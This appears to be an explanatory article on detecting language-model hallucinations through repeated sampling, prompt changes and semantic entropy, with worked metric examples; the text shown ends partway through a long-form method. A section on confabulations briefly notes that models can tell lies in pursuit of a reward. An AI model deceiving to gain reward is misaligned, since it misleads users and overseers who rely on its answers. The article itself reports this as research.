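# Finding natural hallucinations in language models by repeated sampling and prompt changes

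## What counts as a hallucination and where test cases come from

A large language model is a program that produces text in small steps, after training on a very large body of writing. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is fluent but false, or fluent but unsupported by the source the model had to work from. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines the term in much the same way.

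Hallucinations are easy to count with an answer key, but people usually ask a model questions because they don't have the answers. Two techniques are meant to find hallucinations without a key. Repeated sampling means giving the model the same prompt several times and looking for disagreement among the answers. Prompt perturbation means deliberately changing the prompt, for example by rewording the question or withholding a useful document, and recording whether the answer changes or errors become more frequent.

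### How one prompt yields many answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author. They told it to reply in day-month form and only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. The answers all differed, and all were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

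A language model's answers to the same prompt vary because each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, is drawn at random. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the software draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over all the answers the model could write, and a sample is one random draw from that distribution.

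A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In an invented example, the probabilities for the first part of the birthday are 60% for 03, 30% for 15 and 10% for 01. They stay the same at a temperature of 1, become about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and become about 47%, 33% and 19% at 2. The order never changes. At zero, by convention, the software takes the most likely token each time. Ten identical answers at temperature zero therefore carry no information about whether 03 is right, because the software repeats the same choice each time.

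A higher temperature also doesn't guarantee that any sample is correct, so disagreement among samples can reveal an error without revealing the right answer. In another test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, but the correct count is 1.

### True, or supported by the source

The definition of hallucination covers both factuality and faithfulness. A statement is factual if it is true, and faithful if the source text given to the model supports it. A statement can meet one standard and fail the other, as when it accurately repeats an error in the source.

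*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between being true and being supported by a source with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but the document does not support it. The document would fully support the false answer, Mars. False documents like this one are easy to make in bulk, and *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested models on passages that contradict common knowledge.

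Models also make true but unsupported statements without any such contrivance. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had models write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London correctly gave the election year as 2016, which appears nowhere in the article. The same sentence also made false claims, calling Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin" and describing him as a hopeful for the Labour candidacy.

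Studies differ on how often such additions are true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material their models added from outside the article was wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reports that much of the unsupported content in summaries agreed with world knowledge. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, since Maynez and colleagues saw the largest share of true additions in models pretrained on general text. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that techniques for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the context they receive.

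Bang and colleagues prefer a narrower definition that limits "hallucination" to output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Under this definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, because its answer matches everything it learned. The wider definition counts that answer as a hallucination. The wider definition is more practical for detection work because outsiders can check a statement against a source or the world, but they can rarely search a model's training data.

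Automated checks of faithfulness usually rely on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Goldsmith won the primary with 70% of the vote" entails "Goldsmith won the primary", but not the reverse. Researchers train classifiers to estimate whether one text entails another. One of these, FactCC, labels each sentence of a summary as entailed or not entailed by the source. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) objects that a yes-or-no verdict puts a mild paraphrase and a complete fabrication in the same category. Even so, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment by the source tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than the usual measures of overlap with a reference summary did. An entailment verdict is still another model's estimate and is subject to that model's errors.

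### Natural, induced and synthetic errors

A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. Testing one requires a set of answers whose errors are already known, and people who build these test sets get the errors in different ways. Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish three origins for the errors in *Mycelium*, a study of such test sets.

Natural errors are those a model makes on its own during an ordinary task. Dataset builders collect outputs and then look for mistakes, as in RAGTruth, where human annotators marked unsupported passages in models' answers and summaries. Belikova and Rykov consider this method the closest to what happens in deployment, though error rates are hard to control and vary between models.

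Induced errors, which Belikova and Rykov call "semi-natural", are also the model's own, since nobody tells it what to get wrong, but dataset builders create conditions that make errors more likely. For PsiloQA, they withheld the passage that a model would have needed to answer the question. For HaluEval-Wild, they chose real user queries because models were likely to answer them incorrectly.

Synthetic errors are errors that someone has put into a text. The builders of HADES, for example, masked a few chosen words in a text and had a language model fill the gaps, which sometimes produced a falsehood (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*).

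These labels are not settled. Belikova and Rykov also co-wrote the PsiloQA paper, *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025), which lists the dataset's answers as "natural" in a table and calls the dataset "synthetic" in a section heading. A reader who sees "natural" in a paper on hallucinations has to check how the data was made.

Researchers write errors by hand, rather than collecting those that models produce, mostly because natural errors are expensive to find. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between models and cost a lot to annotate. Chen and colleagues, for example, put 18 annotators through two rounds of training to label answers to questions about long documents. Individual accuracy was still only about 77%, so they collected up to six votes per sample. Nobody has to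 search for inserted errors, because whoever inserted them knows where they are. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) argues that synthetic cases are justified because developers of a real product may have hardly any natural errors to test with, but concedes that natural ones are more valuable and that conclusions from synthetic data carry a risk.

That risk follows from what a score is. Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B (a standard test set with its labels and scoring rule) as an average:

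S(d; B) = the mean, over the cases in B, of the agreement between d's verdict and the correct label.

The average is taken over the particular errors in B, so replacing those errors can change it even if the detector stays the same. A set of natural errors reflects the mix of failures that certain models make on one task. A set of induced errors contains too many of the failures that its conditions provoke. Synthetic errors can contain traces of how they were made, such as a substituted word that doesn't fit its sentence. A detector may score well by spotting these traces, even if it can't recognise a falsehood that a model would write unprompted. Belikova and Rykov conclude that success on synthetic data does not necessarily carry over to natural failures.

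### Scoring a detector by hand

The most common metric in this literature is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5.

Six answers are enough to compute one. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers and three right ones the following scores, where a higher score means the answer is judged more likely to be wrong.

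| Detector score | Answer is | Right answers with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | wrong | 3 |
| 0.7 | right | |
| 0.6 | wrong | 2 |
| 0.3 | right | |
| 0.2 | wrong | 1 |
| 0.1 | right | |

Three wrong answers and three right ones make nine pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of them, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. (A tie would count as half.) The wrong answer at 0.2 accounts for two of the three misranked pairs. If the detector measured disagreement between samples, a score this low would mean that the model repeated the error almost every time.

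AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the share of outputs that contain an error. The base rate matters to users because when errors are rare, even a decent detector mostly flags correct answers. AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on the base rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A standard way to compute the area is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each wrong answer, and take the mean. In the table, the precision is 1 out of 1 at the first wrong answer, 2 out of 3 at the second and 3 out of 5 at the third, so the mean is about 0.76.

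If we replace each right answer with ten right answers that have the same score, the base rate falls from 50% to about 9%. The AUROC stays at 0.67, because the proportion of pairs in the correct order has not changed. The three precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, so the AUC-PR drops from 0.76 to about 0.43, even though the detector has not got worse. A random ranking has an AUC-PR roughly equal to the base rate, so an AUC-PR means very little if the base rate isn't reported with it. Here, 0.43 should be compared with 0.09, and the earlier 0.76 with 0.5.

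The share of hallucinated answers in a test set also depends on choices its builders make. Chen and colleagues list four sets of questions with source documents, in which 29.1% to 50% of answers are hallucinated. The share in their own set is 35%, partly because they kept questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, to find more errors per hour of annotation. They did not alter the answers, so the errors are natural, but users would encounter them at a different rate.

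In one of their comparisons, a detector that checks an answer against three further samples reached an AUROC of 0.908 on the synthetic errors of HaluEval and 0.584 on the natural errors of RAGTruth. The two sets also differ in their questions and models, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

### What a detector can use

Black-box methods use only the text of the prompt, the answer and any further answers the model gives. They suit commercial models that people can reach only through a chat window or a paid interface, but they need extra computation because every additional sample is another full answer. White-box methods use the model's internals, including the probabilities it assigned to each token and its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text). Belikova and Rykov point out that these signals may reveal failures that the text does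 not, but that they require an open model and often work for only one architecture or even one saved version of it.

With access to token probabilities, a white-box method can measure some of what a black-box method has to infer. In the birthday example, a black-box method must infer from three dates that the distribution is broad, whereas a white-box method can read off how much probability the model put on 03. Neither method checks the date against an external source. Belikova and Rykov describe consistency as only an indirect proxy for factual support, and the same caution applies to a model's confidence.

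### Four views of what these methods can find

Researchers who accept all of the above can still expect very different things from sampling and prompt changes. The most optimistic view of sampling is that resampling exposes errors, because a model without the relevant fact spreads its probability over many answers, as with the birthday, and a few samples are enough to show this. Another view is that rewording a question exposes errors that resampling misses, because an answer may be stable under one phrasing but change under another with the same meaning.

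Some argue that prompts that change the error rate, such as questions without their source passage, produce usable test cases with far less effort than waiting for natural errors. This depends on whether the induced errors resemble those that occur in ordinary use.

The most sceptical view is that only evidence from outside the model can expose some errors. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives a reason to take this view seriously: a model may learn a false claim that appears often in its training data, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. The model could then repeat the claim in sample after sample, perhaps however the prompt is worded. Alansari and Luqman note that detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty often fail when the model is confident and wrong.

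## Checking a response against further samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) argue for resampling in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentioned Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the model spreads its probability over many professions because the name doesn't identify a particular person, so it will often draw a wrong one. A second sample will probably make Messi a footballer again but give John Smith a different job. In a longer text, facts the model has learned should likewise recur across samples, while details it invents should vary.

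If that is right, a user can check a response with nothing except more responses, even on subjects that no reference work covers.

### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

Manakul and colleagues generated the response to be checked at temperature 0, then sampled 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1. They tried five methods of scoring each sentence of the first response by comparing it with all 20 samples. With most methods, the score runs from 0, for a sentence that the samples support, to 1, for a likely hallucination.

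The method that takes the least computation counts words. An n-gram model estimates how likely a word is from how often it, or a short sequence containing it, occurs in a body of text. Manakul and colleagues built one from the 20 samples and the main response, then scored each sentence of the response by its least likely word. Single words worked about as well as longer sequences, so the method essentially flags sentences containing a word that rarely appears in the samples, such as a birth year found nowhere else.

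BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are by comparing numerical representations of their words. In each sample, the software finds the sentence most similar to the one being tested. It then averages these similarities over the samples and subtracts the average from 1. A likely weakness is that two sentences that differ only in a birth year still score as very similar.

In the question-answering version, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another model answers them from the main response, then from each sample. The score rises as more samples lead to a different answer, and samples that don't contain an answer count for less.

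The entailment version uses an entailment classifier, which reads a sample Sₙ and the sentence rᵢ, and produces a raw score for entailment, z_e, and one for contradiction, z_c. The formula converts these into a probability and averages it over the N samples:

P(contradict | rᵢ, Sₙ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

S_NLI(i) = the mean of P(contradict | rᵢ, Sₙ) over the N samples.

The classifier also has a neutral category for pairs where neither relation holds, but the formula leaves it out. If a sample doesn't mention the matter and the two raw scores are equal, the result is 0.5.

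For the prompting version, a language model acts as judge. It receives one sample and the sentence, and has to answer Yes or No to the question of whether the sample supports the sentence. Yes counts as xₙ = 0, No as xₙ = 1, and any other reply as 0.5. The score is again an average:

S_Prompt(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

Suppose that a response about an imaginary composer contains the sentence "She was born in Leeds in 1931", and that we have five samples.

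| Sample | Birth according to the sample | Judge's answer | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds, 1931 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Leeds, 1934 | No | 1 |
| 3 | York, 1928 | No | 1 |
| 4 | not mentioned | No | 1 |
| 5 | Leeds, 1931 | Yes | 0 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. The fourth sample adds a full point although it contradicts nothing, because the judge has to look for support. In the entailment version it might add only about 0.5. The second sample also adds a full point, even though it agrees about Leeds, so the user can't tell from the final score that the year is more doubtful than the city. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) describes a way to separate the two by breaking the text into single facts and scoring each one, which takes more calls to a model.

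### The test on GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues found no standard test set for this task, so they made one. They chose 238 subjects, mostly people, from WikiBio, a collection of the openings of Wikipedia biographies. For each subject, they prompted GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) with "This is a Wikipedia passage about" and the subject's name. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences of the resulting passages. They judged 39.9% to be major-inaccurate, meaning entirely made up and unrelated to the subject. Another 33.1% were minor-inaccurate, with some false information about the right subject, and 27.0% were accurate.

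Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.595 for the three labels and 0.748 after merging the two kinds of inaccuracy. The annotators therefore agreed more on whether a sentence was accurate than on how inaccurate it was. When the two disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the worse label.

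The errors in this set are natural, since GPT-3 made them while writing an ordinary kind of text. (Manakul and colleagues call the articles "synthetic" only because a model wrote them.) But the 73% figure depends on the prompt and the subjects, so it isn't GPT-3's natural error rate. The prompt requires an encyclopedia article and doesn't encourage the model to admit that it doesn't know the person. Manakul and colleagues drew the subjects from the longest fifth of the WikiBio articles to avoid very obscure people, but 32 of the 238 passages were still entirely invented. The same model with the same prompt would surely have made far fewer errors in passages about capital cities.

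The next table gives AUC-PR as a percentage for two tasks. The first is to find sentences with any inaccuracy. The second is to find the major-inaccurate sentences after removing the 32 wholly invented passages.

| Method | Any inaccuracy | Major inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 72.96 | 29.72 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.21 | 38.89 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 |
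| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 |
| SelfCheckGPT, n-gram (single words) | 85.63 | 41.04 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 92.50 | 45.17 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.42 | 53.19 |

The base rate is 73%, so a random ranking would score about 73, and the prompting version's 93.42 is about three quarters of the way from there to a perfect score. On the second task, its score is only a third of the way from random to perfect. That task is harder partly because a detector loses points for ranking a sentence with a minor error above one with a major error.

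Token probabilities do better on the first task when each sentence is scored by its least likely token (87.51) than by the average over its tokens (83.21). The higher score beats the BERTScore, question-answering and n-gram versions, so drawing 20 samples wasn't enough to outdo the model's own probabilities. The clear gains came from the versions that used a capable classifier or language model to make the comparison. On the second task, though, all five versions beat both token measures.

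For users who can't see a model's probabilities, those of an open model were a poor substitute. On the first task, average token probability scored 75.43 with LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, and 67.70 with OPT-30B, worse than a random ranking.

The best evidence for resampling comes from an experiment in which Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The prompting version then scored 93.59 on the first task, against 93.42 with samples. Further output from a model that got most of its sentences wrong was therefore about as useful for spotting inaccuracies as a reference text. The reference was short, so it can't have been enough to check every claim. On the second task, the prompting version did much better with the reference than with samples, scoring 65.26 against 53.19.

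These numbers are out of date, because OpenAI has long since replaced text-davinci-003. They show that variation between samples carried a lot of information about errors in that one model's biographies.

### Making the model address the same point twice

In the Leeds example, one of the five samples didn't mention the composer's birth. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by making the model write a second sentence on exactly the point being checked.

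For each sentence in a text, an extraction program picks out a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He", "was born" and a date. The model then receives the text up to that sentence, together with the subject and the relation, and writes a new sentence that supplies the missing object without seeing the original sentence. Finally, a language model reads both sentences, explains whether they contradict each other, and then answers Yes or No.

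In one case, ChatGPT had written that William T. Freeman, a professor at MIT, was born on August 15, 1955. When it had to fill the gap, it wrote 1960. He can't have been born in both years, so we know without looking anything up that at least one of the sentences is false. Both are false, since Wikipedia gives 1957.

A real contradiction therefore proves that at least one of the two sentences is wrong, whereas a high SelfCheckGPT score may only mean that few samples mention the matter. But a contradiction doesn't prove that the original sentence is wrong. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators judged both sentences non-factual (a label they also gave to sentences for which they found no support online). In the others, the original sentence could be true.

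How often the second sentence contradicts the first depends heavily on how much freedom the model has in writing it. When Mündler and colleagues only asked ChatGPT to continue the text, the new sentence was often about something else, and they got contradictions for only 5.1% of sentences. Asking it to rephrase the original sentence gave 0.2%, because a rephrasing keeps the meaning. Having it write and answer questions about the sentence gave 10.3%, and the gap-filling prompt gave 17.7%.

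The gap-filling prompt also exposes errors that plain resampling at temperature 0 cannot. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote their second sentences at temperature 0. When Mündler and colleagues had ChatGPT write the original text at temperature 0 too, their detector still flagged 17.4% of sentences. The two sentences can still differ because they come from different prompts, so the method relies partly on changing the prompt as well as on sampling.

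The main test covered 360 descriptions of 30 subjects by four models. The share of sentences with a contradiction ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as judge, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was between 78.6% and 83.7%. These F1 scores measure how well the judge recognises contradictions in the pairs it reads, not how many false sentences the whole procedure finds. If the model gives the same wrong birth year twice, there is no contradiction to recognise, and Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can be consistently wrong.

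They also report that their method clearly beat SelfCheckGPT, both at recognising contradictions and at finding false sentences with 20 samples. However, they compared it only with the BERTScore, question-answering and n-gram versions, not with the stronger entailment and prompting versions.

As with the biographies, the error rate depends on whom the texts are about. Mündler and colleagues chose the 30 subjects to cover different levels of fame and left out any that the models refused to describe or had no relevant information about. On a second set of 100 subjects, their detector flagged 12.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, with more flags for less popular subjects, but no one checked these flags by hand. On the first set, the detector's precision and recall were nearly equal, so the number of sentences it flags should be close to the number that contain a contradiction. The drop from 17.7% to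 12.7% is therefore probably due more to the choice of subjects than to any change in the detector.

Both methods also depend on the judge. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT answer the same 7,632 support questions, and the two gave different answers to 18% of them. ChatGPT recognised 83.2% of the contradictions in its own text, while Llama 2 70B recognised 45.8% and Vicuna-13B 25.1%. Mündler and colleagues looked at some of the contradictions Vicuna missed and found that it tended to make up reasons why the sentences were compatible. Asking ChatGPT to explain before giving its verdict raised its F1 score from 73.1% to 83.7%.

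A search engine can't settle every claim. In Mündler and colleagues' study, the annotators could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictory claims with Wikipedia or a web search. For claims like these, comparing the model's responses with each other may be the only check available. Giving ChatGPT retrieved text didn't remove the problem either. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, retrieval reduced the share of answers that the detector flagged from 18.2% to 12.7%.

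### Cutting the cost of repeated generation

Checking 1,908 sentences against twenty samples each means asking 38,160 times whether a sample supports a sentence. Manakul and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $200 with GPT-3 or $20 with ChatGPT at the prices of the time, excluding the cost of writing the samples. Mündler and colleagues need only one extra sentence per point, but each prompt includes all the preceding text. Checking a description took 79 times as many tokens as writing it but still cost only about four cents at ChatGPT's prices.

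The obvious way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. Manakul and colleagues averaged the sentence scores in each passage and correlated the averages with the human labels. With ChatGPT as judge, the correlation was 0.783 with 20 samples and 0.765 with four. The later samples add little because halving the error in a sentence's score takes four times as many samples, and averaging over a whole passage already removes some of that error. If half of all possible samples support a sentence, the score from N independent samples has a standard error of 0.5/√N, which is 0.25 for four samples and 0.11 for 20. A user checking a single sentence doesn't benefit from this averaging.

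Another way to reduce computation is to check only the key facts in a response, instead of generating the whole response again. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) presents a method that picks out these facts and uses a targeted question to check each one. It needs one call per key fact, plus one for a judge, so a response with six key facts needs seven calls.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, keep the full set of samples but generate them faster. Samples for one question often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". As long as a new sample matches an earlier one token for token, the model's probabilities for the next token are the same, so the software can look them up instead of running the model again. This step does not change the distribution of samples.

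Two further shortcuts do change it. If the stored probability of the most likely token is above 80%, the software takes that token without a random draw. It also lowers the temperature for tokens that seem to belong to the phrasing rather than the answer. In tests with two 7-billion-parameter models on four question sets, the full procedure ran 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast as ordinary sampling. The average AUROC over seven versions of sampling-based detectors never fell by more than 0.005.

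Some changes were larger than that average. For SelfCheckGPT with the Mistral model on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.601, although Gao and colleagues write that no reduction exceeded 2.9%. With 400 questions per set, part of that drop could be due to chance. People who use a model through a chat window can't get the speed-up, because it requires control over how the model runs.

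A second model can help without adding much computation if it only handles doubtful cases. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) estimates the extra computation, relative to checking the first model against itself, as p × N_verifier / N_target, where p is the share of questions sent to the second model, and N_verifier and N_target are the sizes of the second and first models. A second model half the size of the first that checks 20% of the questions would add 10%.

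For short answers, it may be possible to do without samples altogether. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, generate one answer at temperature 0 and look at the probabilities for the first token that carries content. Their confidence measure is

φ = 1 − H / log K,

where H is the entropy of the K likeliest first tokens, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over them. For the invented birthday probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, φ is about 0.18. For 98%, 1% and 1% it would be about 0.90. On two sets of factual questions, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this matched or slightly exceeded a check of agreement in meaning among ten samples. Combining the two signals improved the AUROC only a little, which suggests that for such questions the samples mostly reveal what was already visible in the first token. Gabriel and Wang note that the measure has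 limits for long texts and for falsehoods the model is confident about. It also requires token probabilities.

Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, also work from a single answer, but their method needs more preparation. They first use a larger model to learn which internal signals of a smaller model accompany tokens that the larger model would also have generated. They then train a classifier on these and other signals to predict whether an answer is correct. The detectors transferred unevenly to other subject areas.

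Raising the temperature can produce more disagreement among a small number of samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports a test of this at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally reduced the share of questions on which all the answers had the same meaning, but they didn't consistently improve the AUROC, because some of the added variety was unrelated to hallucination.

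## Measuring disagreement in meaning with semantic entropy

Two samples can agree in different words, so any measure of disagreement needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, show what goes wrong without one. Suppose that a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

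H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the answers and the logarithm is natural. Here H is 0.94. Now suppose that the model writes "It's Paris" instead of "Rome". It gives the right answer 90% of the time, but H is still 0.94 because the formula treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

Kuhn and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning before they compute the entropy, and they call the result semantic entropy. Paris then has a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, so the entropy falls to 0.33.

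Full sentences make the problem worse, because a model rarely writes the same sentence twice. If ten samples express one answer in ten wordings, the entropy over distinct strings is log 10, or 2.30. Ten samples that name ten different cities give the same value.

### Grouping answers that entail each other

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method further and tested it more widely. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and used software to group them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. The entailment classifier is given the question along with each answer. "Paris" isn't a statement by itself, but as a reply to the question about France it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

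Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, and this strict rule can cause errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups. This made the semantic entropy high, and the method wrongly flagged a correct answer. A looser rule would have merged the two groups, but it would also merge answers when the missing detail matters.

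The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, or nine if they all mean the same thing. A small classifier can make these comparisons with little computation. Kuhn and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion parameters and checked its groupings by labelling 300 generations by hand. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Its errors distort the measured disagreement, which rises when the classifier misses a paraphrase and falls when it wrongly matches two answers.

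### From groups to a number

The probability of a meaning c, given the question x, is the total probability of all the answers s that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c.

The semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the meanings c.

Nobody can list every answer that a model might write, so Farquhar and colleagues estimate SE from the samples. They add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group, divide each sum by the total for all groups so that the results add up to one, and put the results into the formula. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers have low probabilities. To offset this, they use the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, though they admit that this has little theoretical justification.

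The 2023 paper gives a different estimate, which averages log P over the groups with equal weight. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is 1.20, but the entropy is 0.33. Anyone who implements the method should use the 2024 formula.

Farquhar and colleagues also give a discrete version for models whose probabilities the user can't see. It needs only nᵢ, the number of answers in group i, and M, the number of samples:

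SE(x) ≈ −Σ (nᵢ / M) log(nᵢ / M).

Suppose that we ask for the birth year of the imaginary composer from the previous section and draw ten samples.

| Answer | Samples | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1928 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the ten samples gave ten different years, it would be 2.30 nats. If all ten gave 1931, it would be 0, even if she was born in 1940.

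The value of 0.90 describes the question as a whole, so a user who receives 1931 gets the same warning as a user who receives 1928, even though six samples support 1931 and only one supports 1928. SelfCheckGPT instead scores the specific sentence the user received.

### Errors that are wrong and arbitrary

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect one kind of hallucination, confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws). In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

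They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions. They also exclude lies a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. In their view, these errors may look like confabulations to a user but have different causes and need separate treatment. They say their method doesn't guarantee factuality, because "it does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

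Given this definition, we should expect semantic entropy to find confabulations, since an arbitrary answer is one that varies between samples. Experiments need to test how many of a model's errors are arbitrary, and how often its correct answers vary too.

### Thirty tests on short questions

Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). They gave the questions to six models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. This made 30 combinations of dataset and model.

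For each question, the model wrote one answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer. The model also wrote ten more answers at temperature 1, which were used to calculate the entropy. The AUROC therefore measures how well the spread of those ten answers predicts an error in the low-temperature answer. These are the averages over the 30 combinations.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Needs answers already marked right or wrong |
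|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | No |
| P(True) | 0.698 | Yes, up to 20 in the prompt |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 | No |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 | Yes, a training set |

Naive entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers without grouping them, so the gain of 0.099 over it is a fair measure of what grouping by meaning adds. In P(True), the model is given its own sampled answers and a proposed answer, then asked whether the proposed answer is true. The score is the probability it assigns to "True". Embedding regression is a classifier that predicts correctness from the model's final activations. It did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets.

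Semantic entropy was also the most consistent method, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The discrete version did about as well as the version that uses probabilities. But P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it might become more competitive for very capable models. The largest model in these tests had 70 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so the lead of 0.09 over P(True) may not hold for current models.

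Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers would be if the system refused the questions with the highest entropy. Rejection accuracy at 80%, for example, is the share of correct answers among the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy. They averaged this accuracy over all possible cut-offs, and semantic entropy again scored highest.

They argue that 0.790 understates how well the method detects confabulations, because the test also includes consistent errors, which the method isn't designed to catch. They also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, because embedding regression did worse even though it can learn to recognise other kinds. This inference is weak, since a classifier trained on a few hundred examples might do worse for many reasons, including too little data.

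The test conditions also favoured confabulations. SQuAD questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld all such passages to "induce confabulations". With the passages, the models made too few errors to study. Many of the errors are therefore induced, and arbitrary errors may make up a larger share of the total than in ordinary use.

### Testing a long answer claim by claim

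Two paragraphs can agree on some claims and differ on others, so the software can't sort whole paragraphs into groups by meaning. Resampling one sentence at a time also works poorly, because the new sentence is often about something else. Mündler and colleagues address this by having the model fill a gap, while Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions.

A language model first splits the text into separate factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving the answer away. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. The software computes the semantic entropy of these three answers together with the original claim, and averages the results over the six questions.

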